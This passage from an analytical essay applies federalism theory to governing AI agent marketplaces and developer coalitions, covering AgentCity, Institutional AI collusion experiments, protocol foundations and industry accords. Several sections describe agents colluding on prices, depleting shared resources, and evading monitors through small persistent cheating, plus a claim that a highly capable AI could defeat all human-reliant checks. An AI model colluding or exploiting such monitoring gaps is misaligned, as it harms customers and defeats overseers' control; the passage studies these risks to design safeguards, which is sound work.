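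Hard budgets can be slow to help poor regions. Weingast reports an argument that the American South prospered because it had to attract industry without subsidies, whereas transfers left southern Italy dependent. But the South stayed poor for generations after the Civil War, and its later growth was partly due to federal dams and military spending.

### Competition between companies that run agents

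The ten companies in the marketplace could compete in the same way. Each would decide how much its agents may spend without asking, which checks they run before a purchase, and what to charge customers. The center would register identities and stop companies from shutting out each other's agents. Customers could then leave a company whose agents were careless or expensive.

This competition would restrain the companies but not the center, because the marketplace has only one center. To restrain it, the companies need a charter that the center cannot change alone, or another marketplace they can realistically move to.

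A ban on refusing to deal would not be enough to keep trade open, because a company could program its agents to answer a competitor's offers slowly or to use a message format that only its own agents can read. The center would need shared logs to detect such barriers.

Competition also depends on how easily customers can move. If a customer would lose 12 units by changing companies and has a discount factor of 0.9, it will tolerate an overcharge of up to 1.2 units a month. If moving costs only three units, the limit falls to 0.3. To lower the cost, the charter could give customers the right to take three things with them:

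- **Data**, such as standing instructions, past orders and the agent's memory of suppliers. Some of this may be confidential information about other parties, which the old company would have to remove.
- **Identity**, so that suppliers know they are still dealing with the same customer. A registry that the companies share can provide this more easily than ten separate ones.
- **Reputation**, including complaints and unpaid debts.

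An agent's reputation is harder to transfer than a customer's. A customer might replace an agent with one that has a different model and different tools, and copy the old agent's memory into it. Ten thousand honest deals by the old agent are then weak evidence of how the new one will behave. The record of past deals should therefore show which company and which model were responsible for each one.

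Customers may let their agents choose a company, and agents do not always switch when they should. Chen's agents mostly refused to leave their groups even for richer ones, though those groups were arbitrary teams rather than suppliers. But a customer could instruct an agent to compare prices every month. If agents did this well, customers would switch companies far more readily than people usually do.

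### What a hard budget means for an agent

For an agent, a hard budget is a fixed allowance of money or computing time that the center will not extend at other members' expense. If the agent runs out, its company has to buy more or let it stop. With a soft budget, the center might let the agent keep using a shared service and divide the bill equally among all ten companies, so the agent's own company would pay only a tenth of the cost of its waste.

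Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm, for example if it has bought perishable goods but not yet arranged delivery. A better rule would block new commitments when the agent's budget runs low and keep enough in reserve to finish existing ones.

When a whole company fails, the others may want to rescue it. Suppose it owes the other nine 30 units on unfinished deals, and a rescue would cost them 20. They save money by paying for the rescue, even if the charter forbids bailouts. A company that expects to be rescued can take larger risks. If the charter limited what each company could owe on unfinished deals to 15 units, letting it fail would be cheaper than rescuing it.

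Portable data would also make it easier to let a company fail, because its customers could quickly move to another. But a developer that supplies the model behind all ten companies' agents would be much harder to let fail. The companies might rescue it or ask a government to, even if unfinished deals were limited. The companies could reduce this danger by using several developers.

### When competition weakens safety rules

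Customers who leave a company because of its costs may be escaping waste or a useful safety rule. Suppose a check on each purchase costs the customer one unit a month and prevents three units of harm. Whether competition favors the check depends on who would suffer the harm.

| Who would suffer the harm | What a customer expects to gain from a company without the check |
|---|---|
| The customer, who knows about the risk | −2 |
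| The customer, who doesn't know about it | 1 |
| Customers of all ten companies equally | 0.7 |
| People outside the marketplace | 1 |

In the first case, competition rewards the careful company. Adler (2013) similarly argues that people who think a regulation improves welfare should also support competition between American states. The argument holds only if the people who benefit from the regulation are the ones who choose where to live or do business.

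In the second case, the center can publish each company's record of accidents and complaints. In the third, a customer gains 0.7 units by leaving a careful company, although everyone would be two units better off if all ten companies ran the check. This is the same incentive to shirk as with the fraud monitor, so the center should require every company to run the check. This minimum standard would be more necessary if customers could move more easily, because a careful company would lose them faster.

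In the fourth case, the center is unlikely to set a minimum standard. All ten companies and their customers save money by dropping the check, so a center that answers only to them has no reason to require it. The same problem arises when sellers' agents collude against outside buyers. Protection for outsiders would have to come from public law or from giving them a say in the charter. Reid and colleagues likewise identify gaps in agent control that neither individual organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

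The same logic applies to competition between marketplaces. Strict rules can attract members when lax rules hurt those who choose them. This was the case in the 2006 experiment on sanctioning institutions, where shirking hurt only members of the same group. Even under that condition, some of the AI models in the later version of the experiment mostly stayed out of the stricter group.

A company can also use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, just as American states have disguised trade barriers as ordinary regulation. It might refuse to deal with agents unless they have a certificate that only its own supplier issues. The center could allow such a requirement only if the company applies it to its own agents and accepts equivalent certificates from other suppliers.

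## Safeguards against gradual cheating

A center can escape its limits through a series of steps that are each too small to be worth resisting. Suppose the center of the ten-company marketplace raises its monthly fee by 0.02 units and offers nothing in return. At a discount factor of 0.9, the increase costs each company 0.2 units in total. If joint resistance would cost each company one unit, they will all accept the increase, and the center can do the same again next month. After 25 months each company pays half a unit more per month, a loss worth five units.

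A written cap on the fee would help here, because every company could tell when the fee exceeded it. Many other breaches are harder to define or detect, and both the center and the members commit them. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, distinguishes encroachment by the center, shirking by members, and *burden-shifting*, in which one member moves the burdens of the union onto others. A province might lobby for a national tax that falls mainly on its neighbors. A company might let its agents skip their own checks and send every doubtful deal to the shared fraud monitor, making everyone else wait longer.

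In Bednar's model of federations, governments cheat even when their preferences are identical, because each gains from its own breaches and loses from those of the others. The central government is also a player in the model, with its own temptations to cheat. Bednar rejects two popular explanations of why federations fail. One is that their regions differ too much, but countries often choose federation because their regions differ. The other is Riker's suggestion that a union lasts if citizens transfer their loyalty to it, which doesn't explain where the loyalty comes from or why it fades.

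Small breaches also do indirect damage. In *A Political Theory of Federalism*, Bednar, Eskridge and Ferejohn (2001) argue that governments need some assurance that the others are complying. Without it, disputes and suspicion make them less enthusiastic about the union, and some may leave.

### Why some cheating persists

Bednar's model allows full compliance if members can see each other's actions, for the same reason that the trigger strategy works among patient companies. Full compliance is harder to sustain when members see only the overall result. For this case, Bednar borrows the solution from a 1984 model of cartels by Edward Green and Robert Porter. When the price of a cartel's product falls, its members can't tell whether somebody overproduced or demand was weak. They start a price war either way, but end it after a fixed time.

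Bednar later worked out how much cheating remains. Each of *N* members withholds a share *x* of the one unit it owes, and each unit contributed is worth *α* (alpha) units to every member. For the ten companies, *α* is 0.3, so a company gains 0.7 units for each unit it withholds. All members see the same signal, such as the month's fraud losses. It equals the square of the total amount withheld, plus random noise between −*m* and *m*. If the signal passes a threshold, every member loses *Q* units as punishment.

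Because the total is squared, small breaches barely raise the signal. Suppose *m* is 1 and the other nine companies pay in full. A company that withholds everything raises the signal by 1, as much as the worst possible luck would. One that withholds a tenth raises it by only 0.01.

Each member withholds more until the gain from a little extra cheating equals the added risk of punishment. This happens at

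*x* = *m*(1 − *α*)/(*NδQ*)

Patience and harsher punishment both reduce *x*, but neither brings it to zero. The table applies the formula to the ten companies, with *m* at 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and noise alone setting off a punishment in 10% of months. With full compliance and no punishments, each company would gain two units a month.

| Punishment per company | Share withheld | Monthly cost of punishments | Monthly gain per company |
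|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.32 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.53 |
| 8 | 1.0% | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 1.46 | 0.53 |

The harshest punishment almost eliminates cheating, but it also destroys nearly three quarters of the union's value, and almost all of the punishments follow bad luck rather than cheating. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but would usually let more cheating pass. Better information is a less wasteful remedy. If the companies halved the noise and kept the punishment at two units and the false-alarm rate at 10%, they would withhold half as much, and each would gain 1.71 units instead of 1.61.

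The result depends on the assumption that small breaches are disproportionately hard to notice. Bednar acknowledges that full compliance is possible if the signal rises in proportion to the amount withheld and the noise is evenly spread. In *Is Full Compliance Possible?*, Bednar (2006) sets out more general conditions under which some cheating is unavoidable, and notes that people in experiments often cooperate a lot but rarely completely. For companies that run agents, the assumption fits some rules much better than others. A meter can count an agent's queries exactly, so nobody needs to tolerate small overruns. But whether an agent described its goods fairly is a matter of judgment, and a marketplace that severely punished every doubtful description would mostly punish honest sellers.

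### How safeguards cover for one another

Retaliation between members can range from trade barriers to civil war. Bednar (2008), in *The Safeguards of Federalism*, considers it too damaging to use against minor breaches and warns that threats to retaliate can escalate. The American states under the Articles of Confederation had few other safeguards, and Bednar sees this as one reason their union performed badly.

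Bednar adds four milder safeguards, which can act against one government without hurting the rest.

| Safeguard | How it restrains a government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Splits power within the center, for instance by giving the members a chamber of the legislature | Does little once all the parts want the same breach |
| Popular | Voters remove politicians who overstep | Voters may not notice a breach, or may like the policy |
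| Judicial | Courts rule on particular breaches | Courts need others to carry out their rulings |
| Political | Parties discipline politicians at both levels | A party may gain from the breach |

In *Constituting the Robust Federation*, Bednar (2008) argues that none of these safeguards is enough alone but that together they make up for one another's flaws. The mild safeguards can't deter a government that expects to gain a great deal from a breach, so the threat of retaliation has to remain. But if courts and voters deal with most small breaches, members can save retaliation for large ones, which they are less likely to mistake for bad luck. With a punishment of 16 units, each of the ten companies loses about 1.4 units a month if noise sets it off one month in ten, but only about 0.014 if noise sets it off one month in a thousand.

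Researchers disagree about how much the public can help prevent gradual cheating. Bednar (2007) suggests in *An Identity-Based Theory of Federalism* that people who live in a federation gradually come to agree on what would be a major breach, and may then punish the government responsible before other governments need to retaliate. Melnick (2005) is skeptical in *The Federal Safeguards of Politics*, because most Americans ask which health policy is best, not which level of government should choose it, and most politicians drop their support for federalism when it produces results they dislike. These views are compatible if the public reacts only to gross breaches, which would leave smaller ones mainly to the courts. In *Federalism, Judicial Independence, and the Power of Precedent*, Bednar (2001) accordingly puts more trust in independent judges than in political safeguards.

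A European case shows how the layers interact. In 2012 the European Commission proposed the Monti II regulation, which dealt with strikes that interfere with business across borders. National parliaments may object to a proposal if they think the member states could handle the matter themselves. Twelve parliaments or chambers objected to Monti II, and for the first time this was enough to force the Commission to reconsider. The Commission could still have gone ahead, but the regulation also needed the unanimous support of the member governments in the Council, and the Commission withdrew it. If it had passed, the Court of Justice could have reviewed it, although the Court had never struck down a law on the grounds that member states could handle the matter themselves.

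The parliaments could raise an alarm but not block the proposal, while the governments could block it. This seems to fit Bednar's theory, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives an account less favorable to it. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because the Council didn't support it, and denied that it had overstepped. Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat have argued that the parliaments mostly objected to the policy itself. The governments might well have blocked the regulation without the parliaments' warning, so the case shows that a weak safeguard can work alongside a strong one, but not that the weak one affected the outcome.

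Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss 40% of breaches independently, only 6.4% get past all three, but if they all miss the same breaches, 40% do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that the European Union's checks all assume that experts, judges or citizens can understand what an authority is doing, so an AI system far more capable than people could defeat all of them at once. A milder version of the problem would arise if a marketplace's auditor, arbitrator and members all relied on the same AI model to spot breaches.

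### Parties that need to win at both levels

The people in courts and legislatures also need a reason to defend the charter. Filippov and colleagues look for that reason in politicians' careers. They distinguish three levels of design. The first covers the clauses people usually think of, such as those on members' powers, representation and secession. The second is the structure of the national government, including its executive and courts. The third covers whatever shapes individual politicians' incentives, such as election laws, the number of local offices and the party system. This third level is meant to give politicians an interest in upholding the other two.

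They favor an *integrated party*, in which national and local politicians need each other to win elections. Local candidates benefit from the party's national name, national candidates depend on local organizers, and many politicians hope to move from one level to the other.

Suppose a governor could gain three percentage points in the next election by refusing to pass on taxes owed to the center. A governor from a purely regional party would be tempted. In an integrated party, the dispute would embarrass the national candidates, who could withhold money and endorsements worth five points to the governor. The governor would then have a reason to pay without a court order. Likewise, a president who needs the governors' organizers has a reason not to strip the governors of their powers.

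This implies that politicians in a federation shouldn't follow their own voters too closely. Voters in every region want a larger share of what the union produces, and politicians who always acted on that wish would never stop renegotiating the federal bargain. Filippov and colleagues therefore consider some imperfection in representation desirable.

Riker had also given parties a central role, arguing in 1964 that a federation becomes centralized to the extent that the party governing the nation controls the parties governing the member states. American parties were loose enough that a president could not command the governors, so the states kept their powers. Riker explained where the balance of power settles, whereas Filippov and colleagues explain why politicians at both levels of government would want to preserve it.

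Some unions have depended on a single party. Communist parties connected the center with the members in the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and both unions broke up soon after those parties lost control. Mexico's PRI also connected the center with the states, but mainly by letting the center control them. Filippov and colleagues can reply that none of these was an integrated party in their sense, because their politicians did not depend on each other to win competitive elections. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the theory to countries where democracy already works fairly well.

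India is a more encouraging case because its union survived the end of the Congress party's dominance. Congress won every national election until 1977 and governed most of the states until 1967, but the elections were competitive. Belgium's main parties split along language lines decades ago, so few politicians need votes from both communities, yet the federation has lasted. Integrated parties therefore seem to be a useful safeguard but not a necessary one. They may also be partly a result of stability, since politicians have little reason to build a national party in a union they expect to collapse.

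### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, humans judge

Designers of rules for AI agents have borrowed heavily from constitutional theory. The most detailed design is in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which the NetX Foundation published in April. It divides power among three branches to govern agents with different owners.

Agents form the legislature and write *smart contracts*, programs on a shared public ledger that carry out their own terms. An agent needs five sponsors to propose a way to divide up a piece of work. The agents take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds, and then rank all the options, with one vote per agent and at least 60% taking part. The option that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software rejects any law that exceeds the budget or violates the constitution, and a last check confirms that the finished contract matches what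 the agents approved.

Software acts as the executive. Agents bid for the work, and the contract scores each bid 60% on the agent's reputation and skills and 40% on price. Each agent must lock in a record of what it did before anyone evaluates the result, so it can't invent one afterwards. A monitoring program freezes agents that behave unusually.

Humans are the judges, and a panel of at least five people can freeze agents, order sanctions and amend the constitution. Each agent has a registered owner, who also owns every tool or further agent it creates. If an agent cheats, its owner can lose a deposit, although Ruan and Zhang concede that an owner who accepts the loss can keep cheating until somebody detects it. Freezing stops the agent even if its owner can't control it.

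Ruan and Zhang registered 23 hypotheses for their main experiment in advance. In each run, 200 agents share a pool of resources and have 200 rounds to complete ten projects of 25 tasks each. Their instructions make 60% of them cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile. The experiment compares four versions, with ten runs of each:

| Version | What the agents have |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No rules |
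| Emergent | Rules in their instructions, with nothing to enforce them |
| Structural | Agent-made laws that software enforces |
| Full | The same laws, plus deposits, rewards and a simulated panel of judges |

Halfway through the experiment, another 15 hostile agents arrive, including five ordered to vote identically. At the same time, 20 agents with good reputations disappear and one finished project fails an inspection. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the projects in the full version and less than 40% in the baseline. A second experiment would vary the number of agents from 50 to 1,000.

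AgentCity had no results to report in April because its experiments were still running, and the paper did not yet name the main model. The only completed work was pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, so the paper offers evidence of how such a system could work but does not yet show that one does.

The design also leaves some questions open whatever the results. Ruan and Zhang cite research in which people obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules that others imposed. But their own test compares rules that software enforces with rules that appear only in instructions, so enforcement could explain any rise in compliance, regardless of who wrote the rules. Ten runs per version are enough to detect only very large effects. The simulated judges also follow fixed rules, which makes them more consistent than a real panel would be.

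AgentCity looks weakest against gradual cheating. Its monitor reacts to unusual behavior, but an agent that always does slightly poor work may look normal. Ruan and Zhang also say their system may miss small groups of colluding agents, or groups that coordinate only on important votes.

### Institutional AI

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose a different approach called Institutional AI. They argue that a fixed list of principles for each model is not enough, because agents that are safe on their own can still fail together. Rules need continual revision, and the agents would do much of that work themselves by noticing when the group's behavior drifts and proposing new rules. They would also rate how well their peers comply and give less influence to those that don't. Separate agents would make rules, interpret them and carry out tasks.

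Peer ratings suit small breaches, since they can reduce an agent's influence slightly without a trial or a collective punishment. But they rely on agents to judge each other well, and the agents in Teo's experiment often punished those that had contributed most. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising agents may share the biases of the agents they watch, or collude, and recommend several independent sources of oversight. Their December 2025 paper describes functions rather than a working system and contains no experiment.

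A month later, an overlapping group of researchers tested a narrower version in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They put pairs of agents in simulated markets where each firm decides how much of several products to supply. The firms can raise prices by dividing the products between them instead of competing. The researchers compared an ungoverned market, a market whose agents' instructions banned collusion, and a market with public rules that software enforced. In the last market, one program looked for signs of collusion in the market's results, and another applied penalties that the rules specified in advance.

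Across six combinations of models and 90 runs of each version, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs in the ungoverned market to 5.6% under enforced rules. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that automatic penalties restrain members, including when the victims are customers outside the group. The experiment didn't test the more ambitious parts of the 2025 proposal, because the researchers wrote the rules and the agents didn't revise them or rate each other.

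### Which safeguards are missing

The three designs contain very different versions of Bednar's safeguards.

| Safeguard | AgentCity | Institutional AI proposal | Market experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Three separate branches | Separate roles for agents | Separate programs to detect and penalize |
| Judicial | A human panel | Agents that interpret the rules | Automatic penalties |
| Popular | Agents vote on working rules, but not on who judges them | Agents reduce each other's influence | None |
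| Political | None | None | None |

All three cover cheating by members much more fully than encroachment by the center. In AgentCity, four official agents register members, run debates, check proposals and turn approved ones into contracts. Member agents don't elect these officials, and Ruan and Zhang assume the officials are trustworthy. Member agents can't change the procedures for making laws either. The panel can amend the constitution, and only panel members can penalize a panel member. By Riker's criteria, this is closer to a unitary state than to a federation, since nothing guarantees the members' powers. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) extends the same separation of powers to joint ventures between organizations, where such a guarantee would matter more.

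Members also need a remedy when the enforcement software is wrong. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes rules that make a breach impossible from rules that punish it afterwards. Blocking works well against small breaches because it doesn't depend on a threat, but a faulty program can block honest agents just as reliably. Ghoroghi therefore wants the program to report its uncertainty and give reasons, and its decisions to be open to appeal.

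None of the designs has anything like an integrated party. A developer whose model runs both the members' agents and the center's officials would have an interest in the whole system, but it would resemble a single dominant party more than one that has to win support at both levels. The managers in the Hierarchical Game did win elections, but for only one level of office. Companies could build a rough substitute by dividing their marketplace into sectors, each with its own rules and committee. Anyone who wanted a seat on the center's board would first have to serve on a sector committee and then win votes from companies in several sectors. Executives who wanted a seat would therefore have a reason not to cheat other sectors, and board members would have a reason to respect the committees' powers if they needed the committees' support for reelection.

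Candidates in such elections would probably form alliances and ask their supporters to vote alike. AgentCity would treat this as an attack, because its software flags agents whose rankings are too similar and delays proposals when a suspected bloc holds the deciding votes. These checks are a sensible precaution against secret collusion, but they would also obstruct an open party. A charter could let groups register publicly as parties and apply the stricter checks only to agents that coordinate without registering.

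## Why AI developers would give up control to a shared body

AgentCity and similar designs assume that a center already exists. Companies would have to agree to set one up, and each would lose the final say over something it now decides alone. What a company could gain in return depends on its business.

| Type of company | Possible gain | What it would give up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Assurance that its rivals bear the same safety costs | The last word on when to train or release a model | Developers that stay outside overtake it |
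| Developer of small or open models | Proof of safety that large customers accept | Time and money for audits | Larger members write rules that it cannot afford |
| Deployer | Agents that work with other companies' agents | Some choice of formats and suppliers | Dependence on rules that developers control |

Developers have already handed over one thing, the protocols that their agents use to communicate.

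### Who controls the agent protocols

In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) that lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Two months later it gave the specification and its software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google then shared control with other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, through a steering committee on which each company has one seat.

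In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data. It gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when the Linux Foundation set up that body in December 2025. According to the announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), Block also contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

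Votes at the Agentic AI Foundation depend heavily on money. Its eight Platinum members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each pay \$350,000, or \$370,000 if they don't already belong to the Linux Foundation. Each has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, which influences the budget and the choice of new projects, and a representative on the committee that reviews proposed projects. The Platinum tier is full, so no other company can buy a guaranteed board seat. Companies with fewer than 100 employees can join for \$5,000 to \$10,000, and associate members have no vote.

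Money doesn't fully explain who has influence, however. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced in February that 18 new Gold members had joined. At the listed rates, they owe at least \$3.6 million in total, more than the eight Platinum members combined, but none has a guaranteed seat of its own on that review committee. The founders seem to have kept the strongest position because they arrived first and brought the projects.

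Anthropic gave up only some of its control over MCP when it donated the project. It can no longer close MCP or change its terms for everyone else. But MCP's maintainers, led by an Anthropic employee, announced that the project would keep control of its own technical direction, while the foundation's board would handle money, members and new projects. Anthropic also kept full control of its models and products.

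Members can leave without losing much. A member that stops paying loses its votes, but the open-source licenses still let it use and change the code and publish a rival version under another name. By Riker's criteria the foundation is hardly a federation, because it has authority over a shared asset but almost none over its members' conduct.

Competitors may hesitate to build on a protocol that a rival could later restrict, which is one reason to give it away. This concern was probably not decisive for MCP, since OpenAI and Google had both announced support for it months before Anthropic gave it away, and its license already limited what Anthropic could do to them. The transfer did more to reassure companies that were planning years ahead or wanted a formal say in the protocol.

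### Why a message format needs little enforcement

Suppose the ten companies in the marketplace use a common message format, and each gains 0.2 units a month for every other company whose agents can read its messages, or 1.8 units in total. A company could switch to a private format that suits its own products better and gain 0.5 units a month, but it would lose the 1.8. It would be 1.3 units a month worse off, so no one has to punish it for leaving.

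Agreement can come about in the same way. In 2025 IBM stopped developing its own agent protocol and merged the work into A2A. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* quotes the new foundation's director, Mazin Gilbert, as saying that companies join because fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale. Gilbert has an interest in saying so, but the growth in membership fits his explanation.

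A large supplier can still break up a standard. If eight of the ten companies switched to a private format together, each would gain 1.9 units (7 × 0.2 + 0.5), slightly more than before, and the two left behind would gain only 0.2 each. A single supplier whose software all eight use could make this switch with an update, whereas eight independent companies might struggle to organize it.

Reid and colleagues list this kind of fragmentation among the unsolved problems of shared environments. Major suppliers may adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently, so that their customers' agents cannot use common infrastructure. Identity is a particular weakness, because a marketplace that wants to tie every agent to a responsible company needs a way to translate between suppliers' identity systems. Reid and colleagues find that no institution clearly has the job of providing it.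 The foundations are the obvious candidates, but many of their votes belong to the suppliers that would have to give up their lock-in.

Even when members adopt a standard, they tend to neglect the parts that cost money and mainly protect others. MCP's specification made it optional for a server to check who is connecting. In 2025 the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the open internet and examined 119 by hand. All 119 revealed their lists of tools without checking who was asking. Their operators had followed the message format, because the servers wouldn't work without it, but had left out the optional check.

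### Restraint and the rivals who ignore it

A costly safety rule encourages shirking, as the fraud monitor does. Reid and colleagues go further about resources that agents share. They argue that a company whose agents limit their use of these resources will quickly lose out to companies whose agents do not, so the shared framework has to enforce the limits.

Suppose a computing service can handle 100 requests a minute, and ten companies have agreed to send ten each. If five of them send 30 instead, the service receives 200 requests and can answer only half. The companies that kept to the agreement now get five answers each, while the others get 15. This gives the first group a strong reason to send 30 too, after which every company is back to ten answers, minus any lost to the overload. A meter that stops each company at ten requests removes the reason to send more.

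Reid and colleagues cite simulations called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fishery or pasture. Under neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that agents may take more when they see others taking too much. Older studies, however, describe human communities that have preserved shared resources for long periods with monitoring, quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offenses.

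The argument applies less well to developers. A developer that tests its models for longer may sell them later, but some customers will pay for reliability. Developers sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns in September 2026, and Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Both companies survived, but they were leading companies accepting short delays, which is weak evidence that they could survive a long one while their rivals continued.

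*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on November 30. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that Congress require independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He argued that only a law could make everyone comply. OpenAI's founders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

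### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint organization, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes safety guidance and supports research, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It cannot fine a member or stop a release, so it is an alliance rather than a federation.

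An alliance can still be useful. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that each found weaknesses in the other's. Neither company had to let the other decide what to do about those weaknesses.

AI companies have a poorer record on promises that are more burdensome to keep. Between 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more in private, but rivals cannot rely on a promise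 that outsiders cannot check.

The accord of September 29, 2026 covers more companies than the Forum's founding agreement did but creates little more authority. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. The companies were already doing some of what they promised: internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to review the findings.

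Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* includes the description "almost like a constitution". But the accord has no body that can overrule a member, which a constitution for companies would need. Instead, each board judges its own company. Trump proposed a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, but in early December VandeHei and Allen still found no real enforcement.

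Trump also predicted that the companies would police each other, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Companies can shirk policing as easily as they can shirk the rules, and a company that accuses a rival invites scrutiny of its own models.

### A standards authority without a government behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. According to 李's Chinese account of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and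 accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how membership would work.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan is modelled on FINRA, the American body that oversees brokers. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and its power rests on the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so expulsion can end their business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI authority with voluntary membership would have neither advantage, and a developer that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models.

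Large customers and insurers could provide some of the enforcement power the authority lacks. If banks bought only from developers that met its standards, an expelled developer would lose the banks' business. But if the authority could also decide freely who qualifies, its founders could use that power against competitors.

Not every company wants to give up control to a shared body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House had earlier drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. Both have plausible commercial reasons. Meta would be accepting rules that its rivals had largely written, and Nvidia's customers would need fewer chips if AI development slowed.

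### Coordination on cryptography

In December 2026 two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, acted together under pressure from the US government. In a joint statement on December 5, they disclosed that researchers at each company, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). Both companies had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

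The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed the administration's request for a pause but could not establish whether every company agreed.

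The statement contains no promise to pause. The companies even cite a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. What they did announce is mostly in each company's own interest:

- Both will move their own systems to safer encryption by the first half of 2027, which protects their data whatever the other does.
- Both have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. A leak would help attackers and embarrass whichever company caused it.
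- Both are adding safeguards so that their models don't help to develop new attacks. This is the promise most open to shirking, since some customers may prefer a model with fewer restrictions.

The statement names no common body, inspector or penalty. It is an alliance on the promises that are easiest to keep, and it leaves out the pause, which would have required each company to trust the other.

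The government may have supplied some of the missing authority. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". If so, the companies were dealing with an authority above them as well as with each other. They did not create that authority, and no published charter limits it. Their coordination under this pressure is weak evidence of whether they would set up a central authority themselves.

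### Regulation and lawsuits as common threats

A harsh law seems to be the kind of threat Riker had in mind, because it would bind a whole industry and no company could deal with it alone. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found some evidence that companies respond to such a threat. Toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect new rules.

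But developers who face a common threat can still have an incentive to shirk. Suppose a new law would cost each of ten developers five units, and every unit that a developer spends on safety lowers the chance of the law by ten percentage points. Each unit spent would save the group five units on average, but would save the developer who spends it only half a unit, so nobody spends it. A developer that stood to lose 12 units would save 1.2 for each unit spent, so it would act even if no one else did. This may be one reason why the largest companies often lead self-regulation.

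The threat also has to be believable. On the day of the White House accord, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth, which left companies that oppose regulation with little reason to accept a private authority to avoid it. Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding rules, so for them regulation is closer to the central authority they want than to a threat they are uniting against.

A lawsuit against one developer may even help its rivals, but lawsuits unite an industry when they threaten most of it at once, as they did with American tobacco companies. In 1998 the four largest settled with 46 states, agreeing to restrict their advertising and to pay roughly \$200 billion over 25 years. Smaller companies that stayed out of the settlement could have undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring those companies to set aside money for future claims. The settlement held because courts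 could enforce it and because these laws greatly reduced the advantage of staying out. It also protected the large companies' market shares, and critics compared it to a cartel.

### What two industries did after disasters

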